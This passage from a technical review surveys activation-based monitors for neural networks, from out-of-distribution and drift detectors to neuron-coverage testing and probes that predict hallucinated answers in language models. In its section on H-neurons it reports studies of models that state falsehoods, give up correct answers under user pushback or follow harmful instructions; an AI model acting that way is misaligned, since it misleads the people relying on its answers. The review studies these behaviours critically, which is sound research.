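Here p is the network's class probabilities, u gives every class the same probability, α is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps the result to between 0 and 1. D is large when the network is confident, so z · ∂D/∂z estimates the neuron's contribution to that confidence. This product is similar to the activation-times-gradient score that Shilov and colleagues used to group neurons in Llama.

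A histogram then shows how common each state is on the training images. The neuron's coverage score is

coverage = min(density, r) / r

where r is the density above which a state counts as fully familiar. With r = 1, a state with a density of 2.5 scores 1 and a state with a density of 0.4 scores 0.4. The monitor averages the scores over all neurons in a layer, adds up the layers and treats an image with a low total as unfamiliar.

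Weighting activations by their influence cut the monitor's false acceptances by more than half. Liu and colleagues set the monitor to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photos and tested it on photos of plants and animals from another collection. Using the last block of a 50-layer network, it wrongly accepted 35.72% of these with raw activations, 33.57% with gradients alone and 16.58% with the product of the two.

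### Benchmark results

The usual measure in this field is AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Olber and colleagues ran 308 experiments with seven image collections. They tuned each method on one kind of unfamiliar image and tested it on another, which is fairer than using the same kind for both. With the network VGG-16, their method averaged 0.914 and the best rival 0.884. With ResNet-50, the averages were almost equal, at 0.857 and 0.856. The methods differed much more on some image collections. For ResNet-50 networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their best version scored 0.848 and the best rival 0.934.

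Liu and colleagues compared their method with 21 others, all without changing the trained network. These are average scores, with the best of the rivals they list in their main tables:

| Familiar images | Network | Liu and colleagues | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.946 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.870 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 0.932 | 0.928 |

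ASH, which removes many of the activations in a late layer, beat the new method on ResNet-50 but scored only 0.516 on the transformer. The new method's main advantage on ImageNet is therefore that it works on both networks. It did less well on photographs of places when CIFAR-100 supplied the familiar images, scoring 0.731 where one rival scored 0.834. Its performance also depends on which layers it uses. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.584 with the last block alone and 0.853 with the block before it added. It is also sensitive to the constant α. In a test on CIFAR-10, raising α from 100 to 1,000 increased the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 23.5% to 92.7%.

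These results were a record in 2024, but the comparison doesn't include detectors published since then. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason for caution about activation statistics in general. They multiply each weight by the activation that passes through it, record which connections contribute heavily for each class, and use KL divergence to measure how much the classes differ. In ResNet-50, the average divergence between classes was 0.227 on ordinary ImageNet photos and 0.078 on stylised images of the same kinds of object.

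The unfamiliar images also often lay close to the familiar classes, so a monitor that flags distant patterns would miss them. This closeness is sometimes appropriate, since a drawing of a penguin still shows a penguin. When Khaitan and Banerjee tried measures based on activations or outputs alone, the results were inconsistent, and some untrained networks seemed to separate the classes better than trained ones. They offer their own measure for studying networks, not as an alarm, and suggest that reliable detection may require changes to training.

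### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

A network can recognise a cat in a strangely coloured photo and fail on an ordinary one. Suppose it misclassifies 45 of 900 familiar images and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise 100 warnings, but 40 of them would be for images the network classified correctly, and it would miss 45 of the 105 errors.

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, therefore built a monitor for wrong predictions, whether or not the image is familiar. For each class, it works as follows:

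1. Collect the activations of the second-to-last layer for the class's training images, and separate the images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong.
2. Keep the most typical correct examples, about 10% of the training set. This removes outliers and saves memory.
3. Measure the distances among these typical examples, and between them and the wrong ones. The two sets of distances overlap, and the monitor sets its threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the values in the overlap.
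4. When the network assigns a new image to the class, calculate the average distance from its activations to the typical examples, and warn if this is above the threshold.

The errors in the first step differ from those the monitor has to detect. For the class "cat", the training errors are cats that the network classified as something else, but in use the monitor has to detect other things that the network classified as cats.

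Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 experiments and measured the correlation between warnings and errors with the Matthews coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than chance. They also tested the box monitor and several scores based on the network's output. Averaging their published results gives:

| Test images | SENA | Box monitor | Energy (combines all outputs) | Highest class probability |
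|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object (16 experiments) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Altered images, such as blurred or rotated ones (16) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Images designed to fool the network (6) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The two activation-based monitors did best with new kinds of object. Any label the network gives such an object counts as wrong, so detecting novelty and detecting errors are the same task for these images. The network still often classifies altered images correctly, and both monitors raised many false alarms on them. The comparison may also put the output-based scores at a disadvantage, because Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds on the training images, where a network makes few mistakes. They did this because a real user wouldn't know what other inputs to expect.

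They also found that the activations behind right and wrong answers can be very similar. Some misclassified examples were closer to the correctly classified ones than other correctly classified examples were. No distance threshold can separate such cases. A similar problem could affect attempts to predict errors in language models.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested their monitors on wrong predictions, with thresholds that allowed warnings on 10% of correctly classified familiar images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the network got wrong, the original Gaussian monitor caught 10.82% of the errors, barely more than the 10% that random warnings on 10% of images would catch. The version with clusters caught 21.71%. On traffic signs, the original monitor caught 41.13% of the errors and the clustered version caught 49.93%, so even with clustering the monitor missed at least half of the errors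 on both datasets. A simpler alternative, a single bell curve fitted to all neurons jointly, caught 24.21% of the CIFAR-10 errors, slightly more than the clustered version.

### Drift in a stream of images

A camera lens that slowly gets dirty may never produce an image odd enough to trigger a warning. A drift test instead compares a batch of recent images with a batch of reference images to see whether both could come from the same distribution. The test can detect a change too small to see in any single image, though it can't identify which image is the problem.

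Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, summarise each image by its distance from the training images of each class. For one layer, they multiply every weight by the activation it carries, which gives a matrix, and calculate the distance between this matrix and the average matrix for the class. This simplifies to

d_c = √[ Σ_k ‖w_k‖² (a_k − ā_k)² ]

where a_k is the activation of input neuron k, ā_k is its average for class c, and ‖w_k‖ is the length of its vector of outgoing weights. In other words, the method measures an ordinary distance between activations, but neurons with larger outgoing weights count for more.

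With ten classes, each image has ten distances. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the distances in the two batches. Arnal and colleagues report drift if any of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. For comparison, they ran the same test on the network's output probabilities. The table shows how often each version detected drift, averaged over several datasets and over changes that ranged from barely noticeable to strong:

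| Images per batch | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGDiff | 7.4% | 27.6% | 40.7% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| Output probabilities | 4.0% | 15.6% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 59.2% |

MAGDiff's advantage over the output test was largest for blurred digits. At the strongest blur, with half of the images affected and 100 images per batch, MAGDiff detected the change 92.4% of the time and the output test 5.3%. On pictures of clothing, MAGDiff was slightly worse than the output test when it used the last layer (44.9% against 46.2%) but better when it used the third-to-last layer (53.7%). It had no advantage when only the mix of classes changed, for example when more sevens arrived, because the output already represents the classes well and the earlier layers add little information.

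Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, test every neuron separately. They sort 500 reference activations and 500 new ones into the same 30 bins and calculate

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If the result is above 49.588, the new values fail the test, which should happen only 1% of the time without drift. The method uses many small samples because a single very large sample would make even trivial differences statistically significant. A neuron passes overall if more than half of its 20 samples pass.

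They tried this on three networks trained on handwritten digits. When they swapped black and white in the images, accuracy fell from about 90% to between 5% and 11%, and the share of neurons that passed fell below 1%. As they added more noise, the pass rate and accuracy declined together. But only 60% to 77% of neurons passed on normal test images, when nearly all should have. This is probably because the formula treats the expected counts as exact, although they come from a sample of only 500. That error roughly doubles the result. For a neuron whose values are spread over all 30 bins, the average result would be about 58 instead of 29, so the neuron would usually fail even without drift.

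The method can still work as an alarm if the user compares the pass rate with its normal level for the same network. Storing every activation takes a lot of space, so Ayers and colleagues suggest keeping only statistical summaries. They tested only digits. Drift in activations doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since harmless padding can shift a language model's activations.

### Neuron coverage as a goal for testing

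Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead:

coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

A neuron that no test has activated could have an undetected fault, so DeepXplore generates new tests by altering images to activate inactive neurons and make similar networks disagree about the images.

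The table of five invented neurons near the start shows a weakness of this measure. With a threshold of zero, input 1 activates B, C and D, and input 2 activates E, so two inputs give 80% coverage. The other eight inputs activate no new neurons, although they include all four that the network gets wrong. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring a real network close to 100% coverage, and that there are still failures to find after that. The result depends on the network and the threshold, though. In DeepXplore's experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that classify digits.

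Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined whether raising coverage produces better tests. They started with two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool the network, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over each layer. This gave them 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, with different levels of coverage. They then correlated coverage with three desirable properties:

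| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They fool the network | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| The images look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Tests with higher coverage were therefore rarely better and often worse. The method may explain part of the first result, because an attack that must also spread activity may be less strongly optimized to fool the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they don't conclude that it is useless.

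Other researchers had similar doubts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier coverage-based methods probably found faults more because they searched for adversarial examples than because of the coverage itself. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-guided attacks with ordinary gradient-based ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) returned to the question in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and report that the coverage-guided method was less effective.

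Later coverage measures were meant to avoid the arbitrary threshold. Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds up the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons in a layer, including each neuron with itself, and divides by the number of pairs. More varied activity gives a higher value. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower this value. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

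To keep the NLC value from falling, Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the value rises from 25 to 62.5 once 10 and −10 are included. If 10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100 because the other two are ignored. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop, and one layer with large activations can dominate the total.

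Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill. They acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problems of order and missing limits. The determinant would also be zero for any layer with a dead neuron, however much the other neurons' activations vary.

Kim and colleagues also question how researchers judge coverage measures. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a set of adversarial images should have higher coverage than a set of ordinary ones because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that a set of only extreme cases can reveal many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested, so they don't consider low coverage of such a set a flaw in the measure. They accept that NLC may still help to generate tests automatically. They also mention Input Domain Coverage, which measures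 combinations of image properties instead of neurons and correlates strongly with the number of faults found.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they applied coverage to the training data and used it to compare versions of a network. They hypothesized that a network would handle new kinds of image better if its training images covered more of each neuron's possible states. They saved versions of a transformer during training and tested each on a type of image it had not seen, such as sketches. Coverage had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with accuracy on these images, while accuracy on familiar validation images had a correlation of 0.30. The version with the highest coverage classified 74.1% of the new images correctly, compared with 73.0% for the version with the best validation accuracy and 76.2% for the best version available.

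## Neurons that predict hallucinated answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving fluent, confident answers that are false. This can happen on ordinary questions, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, like those for image classifiers, would miss many of these errors. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that are more active during false answers. It reports that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict many hallucinations, and that the same neurons make models comply too readily with users.

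### From ten answers to a few neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever refusing to answer. This filter removes questions that the model gets right or wrong by chance. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

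For each neuron j and each token, they calculated the size of the neuron's output relative to that of its whole layer, a measure called CETT:

CETT_j = |z_j| · ‖w_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here z_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and h is the layer's total output. A neuron with an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 30, scores 0.05. The scores in a layer don't have to add up to 1, because the outputs of different neurons can partly cancel.

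Each response gives two training examples, one with every neuron's average score on the answer tokens and one with its average on all other tokens. Only the answer tokens of false answers count as hallucinations. The other examples teach the classifier to ignore neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a response. (The paper's formula for the labels has true and false answers the wrong way round, but the text is clear.)

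The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's score by a learned weight θ_j, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Training minimises

loss = prediction error + λ Σ |θ_j|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the absolute size of each weight, so a neuron that helps only a little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that can be suppressed with little harm to the model's score.

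### Accuracy on new questions

The tests used one sampled answer per question and equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier had learned only from TriviaQA. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with the result for the same number of random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Neurons selected | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented entities |
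|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
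| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |

The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap", so any confident answer is a hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B's classifier, which uses only about nine neurons, did worse than guessing on these questions, so the method is less robust than Gao and colleagues suggest. The high scores in this column may also be easy to reach, since a classifier using random neurons in Mistral-7B scored 80.9%, perhaps because the truthful responses are mostly refusals, which differ from confident answers in many obvious ways.

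The classifiers also predicted errors better than chance in the base versions of all six models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. At least part of the signal therefore arises in pre-training.

### The over-compliance claim

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
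- adopting false information from the prompt
- giving up a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with the factor, more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful. On this view, a model hallucinates when it supplies an answer because the user expects one.

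The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the four tests measures how often the model answers ordinary factual questions wrongly. The prompts with false information include an instruction to base the answer on that information, so a model that does so is arguably doing what the user wanted. Some of the curves also rise and then fall. Most importantly, the main experiments did not include scaling random neurons for comparison, and tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model less careful.

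### Choosing between two similar neurons

When neurons are correlated, the L1 penalty has a known weakness: it can discard a neuron that carries the same information as one it keeps. Suppose neurons A and B respond in the same way to every answer, except that B's scores are always 1% higher, and the classifier works best when it multiplies A's score by 2. It could give A a weight of 2, give B a weight of 1.98, or divide the weight between them. The L1 penalty is lowest if B gets all the weight, so A gets zero and doesn't count as an H-neuron. If a different sample of questions made A's scores 1% higher instead, A would be selected and B dropped.

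An L2 penalty would keep both neurons because, like weight decay, it is smaller for two weights of 1 than for one weight of 2.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects H-neurons. They adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and selected neurons separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

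Cavus and colleagues also found that a few neurons can predict hallucinated answers. For Gemma, classifiers using two to nine neurons had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. The values for MedGemma were slightly lower. Cavus and colleagues describe some of these results as stronger than the original ones, but they compare the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5 with the original gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different measure. Their balanced accuracy for Gemma on TriviaQA was 71.2%, below the 76.9% that Gao and colleagues report.

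The choice of neurons was much less reliable. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the average Jaccard similarity between selections was 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the question collection. At 0.45, two sets of ten neurons have about six in common. They also ranked the neurons using an L2 penalty and took as many from the top as the L1 penalty had selected. At most a quarter of the L1 selection was among them.

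A classifier can detect false answers using a few neurons even if hundreds of others would work as well. To show that hallucination is localised in those few neurons, researchers would also have to show that the others don't carry the same signal. Groups of neurons that support ordinary predictions also have this kind of redundancy.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compared selected and random neurons more thoroughly, using medical questions and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Selected neurons predicted errors better than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50. With about 300 neurons, random sets did as well as selected ones, and 500 random neurons from one layer predicted errors at least as well as the whole layer. Probes with too many inputs can fit chance patterns in the training data, which would explain why the whole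 layer did no better.

But part of this signal may have little to do with hallucination. The researchers pooled four question collections, and one of the models, Meditron-7B, answered 74% of the questions wrongly in one collection and 5% in another. A probe can score well on such a mixture just by detecting which collection a question comes from, which it could do using almost any few hundred neurons. Meditron's AUROC was 0.80 on the pooled questions, but probes trained and tested within a single collection scored only 0.58 and 0.61 on the two sets of exam questions. The evidence for a real signal is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, whose probes scored between 0.79 and 0.97 within each collection.

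### Does suppressing the neurons prevent false answers?

If H-neurons cause hallucinations, switching them off should make answers more accurate. Cavus and colleagues found the opposite:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

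Suppression lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points, which Cavus and colleagues take as support for the original causal claim. But doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, so the result shows only that the neurons affect the answers. A more favourable explanation is also possible, because the scoring counts refusals as wrong answers. Accuracy would fall if suppression made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered correctly by luck. Separate counts of refusals and false answers would show whether this happened.

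Other attempts to change factual accuracy have mostly failed. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) set H-neurons to zero in three models, which raised the rate of wrong answers by only 0.19 percentage points. Tripling the activations had no significant effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues steered selected neurons in 16 combinations of model and question collection, but this did not work significantly better than the controls in any of them. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 false answers, so they could have missed a modest effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction corrected none of the false answers in any of seven models.

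Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had more success with invented references in Qwen2.5-32B. To handle correlated neurons, they combined an L1 penalty with a little L2, which encourages the classifier to keep similar neurons together. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This produced a separate set of 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a reference. No neuron passed when they shuffled the labels.

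| Part of the reference | Correct, unchanged model | That part's neurons off | Random neurons off | That part's neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Suppression raised the share of correct titles and authors by about 6 percentage points. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so the difference is about six references and could be due to chance. Multiplying the activations by four had a much clearer effect, but amplifying the title neurons also reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than an effect specific to titles. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

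Missing facts could explain many of the failures. If a model never learned when someone was born, changing its activations can't supply the date, just as strengthening language neurons couldn't supply Yami vocabulary. An intervention can at most make the model answer "I don't know".

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found SAE features in Gemma 2 that affect exactly this decision. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they then calculated

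separation = firing rate on unknown names − firing rate on known names

and reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. A feature that fires on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. To find features that work for any kind of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. They excluded features that fire on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. One of them fires on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not on LeBron James.

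Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features. With the "unknown" feature, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions and also refused to answer about a famous player. Removing this feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. With the "known" feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. They used ten random features as a control. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the residual stream, but the removal experiment, which added no vector, also suggests that the "unknown" feature promotes refusal.

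They also traced part of the mechanism. Some later attention heads normally copy facts from the name to the end of the question. The "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name, so they copy fewer facts.

These features control refusal better than they detect errors, because a model can recognise a name and still get the date of birth wrong. To predict errors, Ferrando and colleagues selected a different feature, which fires on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activation before the model began answering separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

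### Alarms when most answers are right

The accuracy figures for H-neurons come from tests in which half of the answers are false. A useful model is wrong much less often, so a larger share of the alarms would flag correct answers.

Suppose a detector catches 77% of false answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 77% of true ones (its specificity), about as good as the Gemma-3-4B classifier on TriviaQA. If 10% of 1,000 answers are false, it catches 77 of the 100 false answers but also flags 23% of the 900 true ones, or 207. Only 77 of the 284 alarms are right, or 27%. In general,

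share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of answers that are false.

| False answers | Alarms that are right | False answers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 46% | 7% |
| 10% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

The detector is still informative at 10%, since a flagged answer is more than eight times as likely to be false as one that passes. That may justify running a quick web search, but not blocking the answer.

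The four models that Vankadaru and colleagues tested show the same effect. Llama-3.1-8B had the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.86, but the model was wrong on only 20.8% of questions. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of the model's errors, only 41% of alarms were right. For Meditron, 74% of alarms were right even though its detector had a lower AUROC of 0.80, largely because the model was wrong on 55.7% of questions. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false answers, so it can't be used alone to predict how many alarms will be false.

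### Transfer to other subjects and tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi trained H-neuron classifiers on six kinds of task with five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested on the kind of task it was trained on, and 0.563, close to chance, when it was tested on a different kind. Transfer between law and science was better, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Some classifiers tended to rank answers in the wrong order, with an AUROC as low as 0.21, though some of the test sets were very small.

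Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between their three question collections. Their TriviaQA classifier scored 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. The classifiers for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common but still worked to some extent on each other's questions, scoring 0.65 and 0.81. This is further evidence that many sets of neurons carry a similar signal.

The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of tasks. The questions in all three of Cavus's collections have short factual answers, while Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code. Calling every wrong answer on such tasks a hallucination is a loose use of the term. A classifier could also succeed by learning which option a model tends to choose wrongly. If a model makes most of its mistakes when it labels code as safe, neurons that are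 active for the answer "safe" will predict its errors on the code task but not on other tasks.

Probes that use more of the network can still transfer poorly. Chen and colleagues trained probes on whole hidden states, meaning all coordinates of the residual stream at one layer. Probes for one part of a reference, such as the title, had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part and 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

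### Probes on whole hidden states

A probe on the full hidden state avoids the arbitrary choice of a few neurons. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that such probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the HaluEval question-answering test and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, show why such scores need checking. In their versions of these two tests and two others, the text that the model reads includes the correct answer. A score based only on the wording of the answers, without access to the model, reached 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A probe with a similar score may be detecting differences in phrasing.

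One study compared 22 detection methods on six collections. In two of these, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the models had written their answers freely. On HaluBench, most methods scored close to chance, but two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.894 on RAGTruth, so hallucinations in this dataset are evidently easier to predict than Hussain and Kantarcioglu's result suggests. They used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training, which may have been too few. The 0.894 is also higher partly because it pools tasks with different error rates, and the average over the separate tasks is 0.859.

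The probes in *Grounding Probes* read the hidden states of a separate "observer" model that processes the finished answer, so they also work for models whose activations are not available. The observer's activations distinguish supported text from unsupported text, even though the observer has no access to the internal state that produced the answer. This makes it less clear that probes find a hallucination mechanism.

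### Semantic entropy and long answers

Some detectors, such as semantic entropy, don't use activations. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. If ten answers group by meaning into sets of five, three and two, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, so the method misses a false answer that the model repeats every time. It also multiplies the compute needed for each question, whereas a probe can use activations that the model computes anyway.

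Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared it with probes on long answers, in which true and false details can stand side by side. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check names, dates, citations and similar details in the training texts. For each token i, the probe calculates

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where h_i is the token's hidden state and w and b are learned. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. These are the AUROC scores:

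| Model and questions | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and requires no training, beat the linear probe on short answers from the 8B model. *Detection Without Correction* reports that simple confidence measures beat activation probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. Probes therefore have the clearest advantage in long answers, or before the model starts to answer, when there is no output to score yet.

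Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. The long-answer probes also detected wrong solutions to maths problems, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for the linear versions, although their training labels concerned names and other details. The probes transferred much better than H-neurons did between tasks, perhaps because Obeso and colleagues trained them on about 25,000 answers covering many subjects.

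Errors in the labels limit the precision of these results. Claude's labels agreed with a human's in 84% of 50 cases. In texts with deliberately inserted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

False alarms also add up in a long text. At a threshold that flags 10% of true details, the best probe for the 70B model catches 72% of false ones. In an answer with 50 details, five of them false, it would flag on average 3.6 false details and 4.5 true ones. If all 50 were true and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%.

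### Using probes while a model is running

A warning is most useful before the user reads the answer, so Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B stop and say "I don't know" when any token's score exceeded a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but thresholds strict enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider this method too unreliable for production use.

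Speed is less of an obstacle, since the probes in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) added little to the 4.3 seconds the model took to generate an answer. Connecting probes to a live service is harder, because the software that runs large models processes tokens from many users in one batch and rearranges them at every step. The *Undercurrent* (2026) library tracks which activations belong to which request, passes them to the right probe and can stop a response when the probe raises an alarm.

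The most promising results come from using the alarm to make the model check its own work. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system for Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Further probes grade this response to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. This costs about a ninetieth as much as checking each correction with a larger model and web searches.

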